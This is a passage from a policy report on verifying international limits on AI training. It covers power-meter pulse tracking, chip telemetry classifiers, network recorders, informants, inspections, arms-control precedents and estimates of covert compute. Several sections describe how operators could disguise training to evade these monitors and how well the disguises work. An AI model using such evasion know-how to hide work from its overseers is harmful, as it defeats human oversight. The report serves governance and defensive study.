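The limit falls to 5.9% only if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips, knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and knows that those chips never cooled down to an idle state. It must also be able to assume that any hidden work resembles one of two kinds that the researchers measured. Kimpson and colleagues say that no independent method of observing the clock speed is ready for use. They calculate that without knowing the clock speed, the verifier gains almost nothing by re-running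 the declared work.

If the 5.9% figure held for the 10,000 H100s in the example, it would still leave room for about 1.5×10^24 operations a month, five times the remainder in the chip-hour accounts. Estimates at a real site would probably be less accurate, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips with the chips' own sensors, while a meter on a building also measures the power used for cooling and lost in the power supply. A meter is therefore useful for showing that chips are switched on and busy, but not for estimating accurately how much they computed.

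Baker and colleagues suggest using the same meter to track how power use changes over time. The verifier would run the declared job on similar chips of its own, record their power use, and check that the operator's chips follow the same pattern. It could then count only the chip-hours that match. One unsolved problem is whether a job could be made to finish faster and still show the expected pattern.

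### Recording the network

The data that chips exchange during training reveals much more about the job than its electricity use does. Baker and colleagues propose attaching recorders to the cables inside a data centre. Each recorder would keep a random sample of the traffic, and trusted computers would compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should have produced. Significant traffic that did not match any declared job would suggest an undeclared one.

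Recording the traffic inside a data centre is difficult. The most revealing traffic passes directly between chips, over hardware that is proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to modify that hardware to make recording possible. Recorders placed farther out, between servers or racks, need no new chip hardware but capture only part of the traffic. Encryption would make the samples useless unless the operator shared its keys. Covering every chip would also take millions of recorders. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

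Operators would have good reason to suspect that a recorder was a spying device, since it handles data from which someone might reconstruct a model. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, published design, and that the operator be able to take apart a random sample of the devices and keep all of them disconnected from the internet. They list both the recorders and the software to analyse the recorded samples as open research problems, so this system is not yet available to verifiers.

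### Recognising training from chip readings

Full accounts of what a data centre is running may be years away, but a verifier could already ask whether it is training anything at all. That would be useful where the operator has declared only inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests.

Training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because it also computes how to adjust the weights.

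Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for signs of training in telemetry, the readings that chips report about themselves. Every second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of these reveals the AI model or the data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics card to the B200, a newer data-centre chip than the H100. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

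They then built a classifier out of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a 30-second stretch of readings looks like training. It was right 98.2% of the time. It also worked well on undisguised jobs on a chip model they hadn't used to develop it, which matters because a verifier will often encounter new hardware.

The classifier's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, where the disguise was new to the classifier and whoever designed the disguise knew exactly how the classifier worked. Disguised training on several chips was easier to catch, with an accuracy of at least 99.6%. Large runs always use many chips, but the largest machine in the experiment had only eight. Rahman and Tajdari expect communication between servers to make bigger runs even more distinctive, but they have not yet tested this.

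A more basic weakness is that the readings pass through software the operator controls. The method works well for a cloud provider checking its customers, because the provider can trust its own software. A government checking a data centre's owner would first need chips that report readings in a form the owner can't alter. Rahman and Tajdari assume such chips for that case and regard building them as the next problem to solve.

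In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current's magnetic field 10 million times a second. Their main collection contains 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI.

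Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with about 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. Guessing "training" every time would have scored 55%. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip updates the weights, probably because it spends much of that time waiting for its memory. This drop doesn't happen during inference. Accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one measurement in 256, so the method doesn't need an exceptionally fast sensor.

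Gargiulo and Kulp have not shown how often ordinary chatbot traffic would pass for training, or training for chatbot traffic, because in all of their inference recordings the model processed a prompt without writing a reply. A chatbot writes its replies one token at a time. They also tested only one chip. A verifier using this method would need a probe on every chip at a site, or on a random sample of chips that it could change without warning.

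### The pulse in a data centre's power

One meter on the power line into the building would be much cheaper than thousands of probes. It can work because the chips in a large training run are synchronised. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. Then it waits until all the chips have combined their results, because the next step must start from the same updated weights.

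During training, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and they draw perhaps 30% less power while exchanging. The cycle repeats about once a second. Thousands of chips go through it together, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users send requests at irregular times and the software constantly adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones.

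A detector that looks for a pulse at one fixed frequency soon loses it, because the frequency drifts. Every chip waits for the slowest, so one overheated chip or congested cable can slow the entire run for minutes or hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham adapted a tracking method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a companion to their study of hidden compute. Sonar operators on a submarine have a similar problem when the hum of a distant engine changes pitch.

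The tracker works on five minutes of meter readings at a time. It cuts them into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds and measures, for each slice, how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The result is a grid, 36 slices long and 23 frequencies high, on which a training run appears as a bright, wandering line. The tracker then searches for the path across the grid with the best score:

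score = (brightness along the path − penalty for changing frequency) ÷ number of slices

Brightness is the strength of the fluctuation relative to what is typical for that slice, on a logarithmic scale. The penalty is one unit for each step to a neighbouring frequency. A real pulse drifts slowly and stays bright, so a path that follows it has a high total brightness and incurs few penalties. Random fluctuations also contain bright spots, but these are scattered across the grid, so a path that jumps between them incurs many penalties. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the tracker doesn't need to examine each one because it only has to store the best path to each frequency at every slice.

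Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of simulated inference sites would trigger it. The tracker then caught every undisguised run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% at the largest drift they tried. A fixed-frequency detector caught 98% with no drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 cycles per second. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the tracker caught only a third of the runs.

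An operator can disguise the pulse, but doing so takes much more compute. The strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, and the tracker still detected 87% of the runs within a day. Another disguise needed 267% more, and the tracker detected every run within six hours. The researchers measured the extra compute by training a very small model, so the figures for a leading model could be different.

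All the meter readings came from a simulation. The training part uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part and have not checked it against a real data centre. They also assumed that the owner hasn't installed batteries large enough to smooth out the building's power use. Some owners may install such batteries to help the grid, and the verifier would then need a meter on the other side of the batteries.

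The test also provides little evidence about detecting small runs. In the simulation, the main job used 90% of the power for AI, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs used the remaining 10%. The innocent sites had these smaller runs too, so the alarm is set to ignore training on that scale. The 0.2 million missing chip-hours in the earlier example equal 278 chips running all month, or less than 3% of the site. A run of that size would probably not trigger the alarm.

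| Experiment | What it measured | Result without disguise | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings in 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | At most eight chips, and the readings must be trustworthy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200, in 930 recordings | About 97% accuracy | One chip, and no inference that generated text |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of runs caught in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | No measurements from a real site |

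### How many alarms would be false

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. An innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, and 5,000 innocent sites would set off more than 14,000.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from a whole day. For each five-minute period, they calculate p, the share of innocent periods that would score at least as high. They then multiply a running total by 1 ÷ (2√p), so the total grows fivefold when p is 1% and shrinks to 0.7 of its previous value when p is 50%. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which takes five periods in a row at the 1% level, or 25 minutes. At an innocent site the total tends to shrink, and the method is designed to keep the chance of any false alarm below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches.

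At 0.1% a day, the arithmetic for 5,000 innocent sites is:

5,000 × 0.001 = 5 false alarms a day

That comes to about 1,800 false alarms a year. Kimpson and colleagues measured a slightly higher rate, three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, which would mean seven or eight a day across 5,000 sites. Because that rate is based on only three false alarms, the true number could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 a day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training, so a single check of 5,000 sites at that rate would produce 153 false alarms. They point out that a verifier can make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more real training.

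Most alarms would be false even with a good detector, because violations should be rare. If one of the 5,000 sites is hiding a run and the tracker has an 87% chance of catching it on a given day, the verifier can expect 0.87 true alarms and five false ones that day. Each alarm would then have about a 15% chance of being real, which is enough to justify asking the operator for its logs but not to accuse anyone.

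Waiting for a second alarm would filter out most false alarms that happen by chance, but not those from innocent equipment that pulses every day. If all false alarms were due to chance, the probability that an innocent site would set off alarms on two given days would be one in a million, so 5,000 sites would produce such a pair only about once in 200 days. But Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's own power controls produce a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, which is within the range the tracker searches. They also tested more elaborate classifiers on five simulated loads that involved no training, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals. The classifiers labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time.

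Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the periodic signals that their own instruments produce and discard any detection that matches. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each data centre. Compiling it would require access to the site, and the operator would have an interest in which signals were listed.

### Telling a predictor's training from an agent's

All three experiments test for training as opposed to inference. An exemption for predictors requires the verifier to distinguish one kind of training from another, and the methods give little help with that. A company that declares a large training run for a Scientist AI will produce a strong pulse, but the pulse will look much the same if the company is really training an agent by the same methods on the same chips.

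A second, smaller run at the same site would be hard to pick out. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their tracker would also respond to permitted training. To tell which run caused a pulse, and how big that run was, the verifier would need the energy measurements that their companion study found so imprecise. Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025, before any of these experiments. They consider classifying jobs from outside measurements a supplement to other methods, because it is too coarse to check a rule that bans particular types of development.

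Reinforcement learning would be the most promising physical clue, since developers commonly use it to turn a predictor into an agent, but none of the three experiments included it. Rahman and Tajdari tested training and fine-tuning, both ordinary and disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of fine-tuning, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated steady training with a regular rhythm.

Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training, which the detectors try to separate. The model generates attempts at a task, which is inference, and then learns from the successful ones, which is training. Generating attempts can take up most of the time. If a system spent nine minutes generating attempts for every minute of learning, a five-minute recording would contain at most one minute of training, and often none, so the tracker might miss the training altogether. However, the alternation between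 the two might form a recognisable pattern, and this would not be difficult to test. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp's probe could record reinforcement learning on a single chip.

Even with a perfect detector of reinforcement learning, a verifier could not always tell whether a system was exempt. A developer could use reinforcement learning to reward a predictor for accurate probabilities, which is consistent with its purpose. Instruction tuning can also give a model goals, but it needs no rewards, so it would look like any other fine-tuning.

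To check the claim itself, a verifier must examine the code and the data. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the verifier supplies and the operator guards so that only a brief result such as "pass" or "fail" can leave. The operator would hand over its training code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier would pick intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that the result approximately matched the operator's copy. It could then search the code for anything the rules forbid.

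The computing and storage needed for verification depend on how often the operator saves a copy of the model's weights. If 1% of the intervals between copies are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, as with missing chips. If a run of 10^25 FLOP has 10,000 intervals, re-running 300 of them takes 3×10^23 FLOP, or nearly nine days on 1,000 H100s. With 100,000 intervals, it takes less than a day, but storage becomes a burden, because 100,000 copies of a model with 400 billion weights take up 80 million gigabytes.

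Re-running the declared training confirms that it produced the declared model. It can't reveal that someone copied the model and trained the copy further as an agent, because that work wasn't part of the declared run. The only trace at the site would be unexplained chip-hours, and to detect a small amount of agent training, the verifier would need chip-hour accounts accurate to about 1% or better.

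Chips that kept their own records could close that gap. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which result. The owner could not delete a certificate unnoticed. This would give the verifier the clearest view of all, but it relies on security features that have often failed. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Flaws in a chip's hardware are usually permanent, so fixing them may mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

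Even with complete access, a verifier would need a definition it could apply. It can search training code for a reward that depends on completing tasks in the outside world, and it can test whether a finished model does anything other than report probabilities, but it can't search for "goals" because code doesn't label them. Baker and colleagues leave writing such technical rules as an open problem, and inspectors would need those rules before they could decide whether a run qualifies for an exemption for predictors.

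## Will states accept inspectors and protect informants?

Instruments can show that a data centre is training a model, but they can't reliably show whether it will be a predictor or an agent. The engineers training it usually know which it will be. If a company registers a run as exempt and then rewards the model for completing tasks in the outside world, the engineer who wrote the reward function could report this to a verifier in one sentence.

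Baker and colleagues describe three ways to get such evidence. Employees can report a violation deliberately or give one away in an interview, and intelligence agencies can discover one by spying. Regulators and treaty inspectors already use all three methods, so governments could start using them sooner than network recorders or chips that keep their own records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also relies heavily on people, arguing that inspectors who worked alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, questioning them and examining the hardware, could make an unapproved run about as hard to miss as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That may be true of declared sites, but a secret site would have no inspectors.

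### Who would know

Large AI projects involve hundreds of people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues identify who would know about each kind of violation.

| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| Agent run entered as exempt | Researchers and engineers on the run, the managers or officials who ordered it, and anyone who helped to deceive the instruments |
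| Undeclared run at a declared site | The same groups, and the staff who manage the cluster |
| Run on a covert cluster | The same groups, and builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers of chips and power, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |

A covert cluster is the hardest of the three to detect with instruments, but it also involves the most people, and spreading a run over many small sites involves even more. Informants are therefore most useful in the cases that meters and registers are least likely to catch.

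If each person who knows has the same small chance of reporting, and they decide independently, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance that one person reports)^(number who know)

If each of 287 people has a 1% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 94%. For 30 people, it is 26%. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, these figures fall to 25% and 3%. Nobody has measured the true chance for AI staff. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues who share the same loyalties or fears don't, so a small, carefully chosen team could be much less likely to produce an informant than the formula implies.

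This counts against an exemption, because a developer needs no new building or suppliers, and perhaps only a few engineers, to turn a lawful predictor into an agent. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI systems may replace some of the staff who could have reported a violation. They suggest requiring automated engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that behaviour, but would then be another potential witness.

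### Listening to employees safely

A government that controls an employee's phone and computer may be able to read or block any message to a verifier. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer in-person meetings. Companies would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office guarded by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit wouldn't identify an informant. The verifier could check the staff list against publications, social media and the usual size of such teams. If a company sent impostors, any of them could report the deception.

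Some employees may have evidence without realising it. An engineer who worked on a run with 16,000 chips won't be suspicious unless she learns that her employer declared 12,000. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company put its declarations on a single computer, where employees can read the parts that relate to their work. Representatives of the company and the verifier would both supervise, without seeing the screen, to make sure that the verifier doesn't read the company's secrets and that the company doesn't watch what the employee reads. The verifier would compare cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, to confirm that these were the same declarations it had received elsewhere.

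The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ about 100,000 people, too many for the verifier to meet, so it would have to focus its visits on the most relevant staff.

Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, paid informants about $600 million in 2023. It pays between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from a tip, so those tips contributed to fines of at least $2 billion. A treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for informants who were no longer safe at home. To discourage false accusations, it could require independent confirmation of an allegation before any payment. Baker and colleagues also propose agreeing in advance that informants could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code.

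The American payments are good evidence that money produces tips about companies, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a state's secret project, whose staff may believe in its purpose or fear prison. Baker and colleagues concede that a determined state might choose loyal people and divide the work so that few of them understood the whole. These precautions would slow the project and narrow its choice of engineers, but nobody knows how often they would fail to prevent a leak.

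### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can work even if no one wants to help. A verifier could ask several engineers the same narrow questions and compare their answers, since people who have agreed on a lie may contradict each other about details they didn't prepare. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them, because the technology could be abused.

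Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected country's consent, and the IAEA has depended on their tips to find secret nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, because an international agency with the right to spy would create a new risk for every member. Countries with weak agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's cheating. But other countries may be unable to check what either rival's spies report.

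All three methods also protect the technical checks. For example, anyone trying to alter a chip's design secretly would have to get the change through several layers of approval at the manufacturer, and many employees would normally hear of it.

### From a suspicion to a shutdown

Most of this evidence will be ambiguous at first, like the alarms from power meters. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly serious responses, beginning with a request for clarification. Past arms treaties set up permanent commissions of experts to resolve misunderstandings before they became diplomatic crises.

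If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can examine one site or company more closely, with more interviews, sampling and satellite images. If doubt remains, it can ask for more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows. Its tests could report more detail than "pass" or "fail", more people could read the declarations, and eventually its own staff might read the code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, because a state might otherwise commit several small violations, each too ambiguous to punish.

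How quickly governments respond to a report matters a great deal. Suppose an engineer reports secret agent training at a site with 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the site can perform 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty, in about seven hours. If the two governments exchange letters for two weeks, the site can perform 48 times that much computation in the meantime. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching the site off for a week would waste about $3.4 million of computing. The disruption to customers could cost far more, but a short pause may still be better than letting the site run during a long dispute.

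Pausing known sites does not stop training on a cluster elsewhere. To check for one, the verifier needs challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to undeclared places that it can demand when it has grounds for suspicion. Baker and colleagues treat these as a supplement, because someone must first suggest where to look. They also note that nuclear inspectors can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. That rule discourages delay, but a state may have reasons other than guilt to keep inspectors out.

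### Why an innocent state might refuse

After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. Yet it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and that the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The security service that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

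Coe and Vaynman build a general theory on this problem. One state might secretly arm, and another wants to check. An agreement has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If we leave aside the lower value of future gains, their condition for deterrence is:

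[s + d × (1 − s)] × V ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that monitors detect it, V is the value of the agreement, which the cheat stands to lose, G is the gain from success, and c is the cost of cheating. The bracketed term is the chance of punishment, because the model assumes that everyone learns when cheating succeeds. That assumption may not hold for a secretly trained agent.

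Suppose s is 10%, V is 12, G is 100 and c is 1. The chance of punishment must be at least 75%, so inspections must detect at least 72% of cheating (d). If cheating is half as likely to succeed in each period and nothing else changes, d need only be 30%, so faster cheating requires closer monitoring. But if inspections that detect more than, say, 60% of cheating would also reveal dangerous military secrets, the 72% needed in the first case is unattainable and no agreement is possible.

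The theory fits several episodes that Coe and Vaynman examine. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but not armies or aircraft, where limits would have needed inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised that Soviet inspectors could visit its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors intrusive but limited access. A sensor at one Soviet missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide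 incompetence than to protect military strength. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's later argument that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between enemies possible.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether each state had complied. Both states would have to trust it. Baker and colleagues add that a neutral agency would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

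### Three warnings from arms control

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this history to a modest AI agreement between the United States and China. Both would declare large training runs in advance, and any undeclared run above a threshold would be a violation. Each country would get warning of the other's large runs and could continue developing AI. This exchange is attractive only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

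In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Suppose 50 tremors a year were ambiguous, one of them was a test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would choose better than that, but no scientific result showed that seven visits were enough and three too few. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

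Drawing on Coe and Vaynman, Daley first warns that the measurements used to check compliance also reveal secrets. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information shows how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites serve its armed forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how far a technology's civilian and military uses affect cooperation. Daley uses it to contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons inside factories full of commercial secrets, and places AI clusters somewhere between the two. An exemption for predictors would make the clusters more like fermenters, because permitted and forbidden runs would look alike.

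The second warning is that better monitoring can also make spying easier. Software that searches compliance reports for a hidden run can also combine them with data on power use, satellite images and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's timetable. A state also has to consider what a rival might learn in ten years from data the state hands over today.

Third, Daley draws on a history of nuclear verification by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher to argue that technical evidence can't settle how much verification is adequate. During the test-ban debate, scientists knew that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions in which it would be easy to hide a test this way, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects the same argument about compute, with opponents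 presenting every conceivable evasion as proof that nothing can be verified.

Fear of spying and doubt about compliance make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians in other states use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected. The missile sensor did this for one simple fact. Daley admits it is conjecture whether anyone can do it for large computing clusters against a hostile state. It would be especially hard to do for an exemption, which still lacks a testable definition of an agent. Daley also recommends that scientists from both sides test the methods together before negotiating positions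 become fixed. The scientists who prepared the nuclear test ban's monitoring system spent two decades on such tests, which is far too long for AI. Violations would need a rapid challenge process and agreed consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

The American security policy think tank NIPP (2026) rejects the comparison with arms control more completely. It argues that treaties count and limit weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries are competing over the industry behind it, including chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a fair objection to regulating AI models like weapons, but inspectors can still count chips, which NIPP lists as part of that industry.

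### The case that verification is possible

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. They conclude this even though they assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

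Their answer depends on the kind of agreement. They think states could already verify a project that pools resources for a common goal and, with political limits, agreements to share chips or knowledge about risks. They think states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, including any ban on training agents, but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify then.

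Part of the five years would go into building simple verification devices and installing them in data centres. States would also need a data centre that both sides had checked and trusted, where software could examine sensitive material and release only the result. This resembles the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose. The two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their support for the idea is not fully independent.

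If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a 100-day run that needs 29,000 H100s today will need about 120 in five years. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals to work for small and large data centres, but governments would have to install and protect the devices at many more sites. The timetable for the proposals also begins only when governments make the effort.

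### What Washington and Beijing have said

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI again. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement.

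By September the US and China were discussing a proposal to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Chinese account of that month's summit in Washington called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

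After the summit, both governments announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither passage mentions verification, declarations of training runs or inspectors. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

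Just after Washington tightened its chip export controls, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By late November neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

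No public statement from either summit appears to commit the two countries to verifying anything about AI. An incident channel relies on a government to report its own problems, so it would not reveal a training run that the government wanted to hide. Either government could still use the channel to ask about an unexplained cluster, much as countries used the commissions under older arms treaties, but neither has described it that way.

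## How much hidden compute could escape notice, and would it be enough?

If the United States and China agreed to verify each other's AI work, some chips would still go uncounted. The most detailed public estimate of how many comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040.

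Scott Alexander, who helped write the Plan A scenario, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal around 2030. They take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit. Lawful AI then improves mainly through more chips, up to an agreed ceiling. Companies must publish their training methods but not their models.

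In its supplement on covert projects, the group considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

### Where the estimate comes from

The group first estimates what share of existing chips inspectors could trace. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would look for the others in the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports an estimate of 98.5% traced and 1.5% hidden. The group then combines a model of hidden sites with a model of AI progress to estimate what a secret project could achieve and when.

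*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large sites that governments could declare. It says the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

This assumes that the United States carries out its side competently and that inspectors get the records. Without those records, outsiders know much less. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* gives a median estimate that chips smuggled into China make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. Even if owners declared many of those chips under a treaty, inspectors would have to trace chips far better than anyone does now.

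*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of research questions, describes its authors' model of covert projects as a current best guess.

### Why the authors expect a hidden project to be slow

In one branch of the scenario, China's secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of that total is used for AI research, so the project has one chip for every 200 doing research elsewhere. One reader calculated from this branch that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The scenario's forecast for the first superintelligence in an unrestrained race is 2031.

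In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, an author gives three reasons for the delay. The project would be hard to hide. It would also have trouble using the expert-level AI systems that are legal in the scenario, because monitors would notice anyone using them for forbidden research. Finally, it would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

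Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* supports the third reason. It estimates that an American national project could gather 27 million H100-equivalents and run them for 100 days. With 500,000 chips, the same computation would take 54 times as long, or almost 15 years.

But the result depends heavily on the size of the hidden project. The supplement's median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. The computation would take about five years with that many chips, or two years and eight months with 2.8 million (1.4% of 200 million). The branch describes a project with a third of the median compute, so it makes hidden projects look slower than the group's own model does.

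The author estimates a chance of around 10% that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The chance that a project stays hidden is higher, because it could do so without reaching that level. The author also estimates a chance of about 50% that the deal itself collapses or badly weakens by 2040.

The group is more confident about the end of the period. By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very sure that no covert project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors. One author gives such detectors only about a two-in-three chance of being developed under those conditions.

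### A small share can be many training runs

Plan A makes hidden compute less important by letting lawful compute grow. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates from the group's figures that world compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. A hidden stock that was 0.25% of the total in 2030 would be 0.0025% in 2033 and 0.000025% in 2040. These shares are the right measure for a government worried that a secret rival will overpower it, because the lawful side would have far more computing power for its defence.

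A government that bans agent training above a fixed limit has to ask how many forbidden runs the chips could perform, and the growth of lawful compute doesn't change the answer. At 40% utilisation:

500,000 × 4×10^14 FLOP per second × 3.15×10^7 seconds ≈ 6.3×10^27 FLOP a year

That is enough for 63 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or one every six days. The table repeats the calculation for the rest of the group's range, using a world stock of 200 million.

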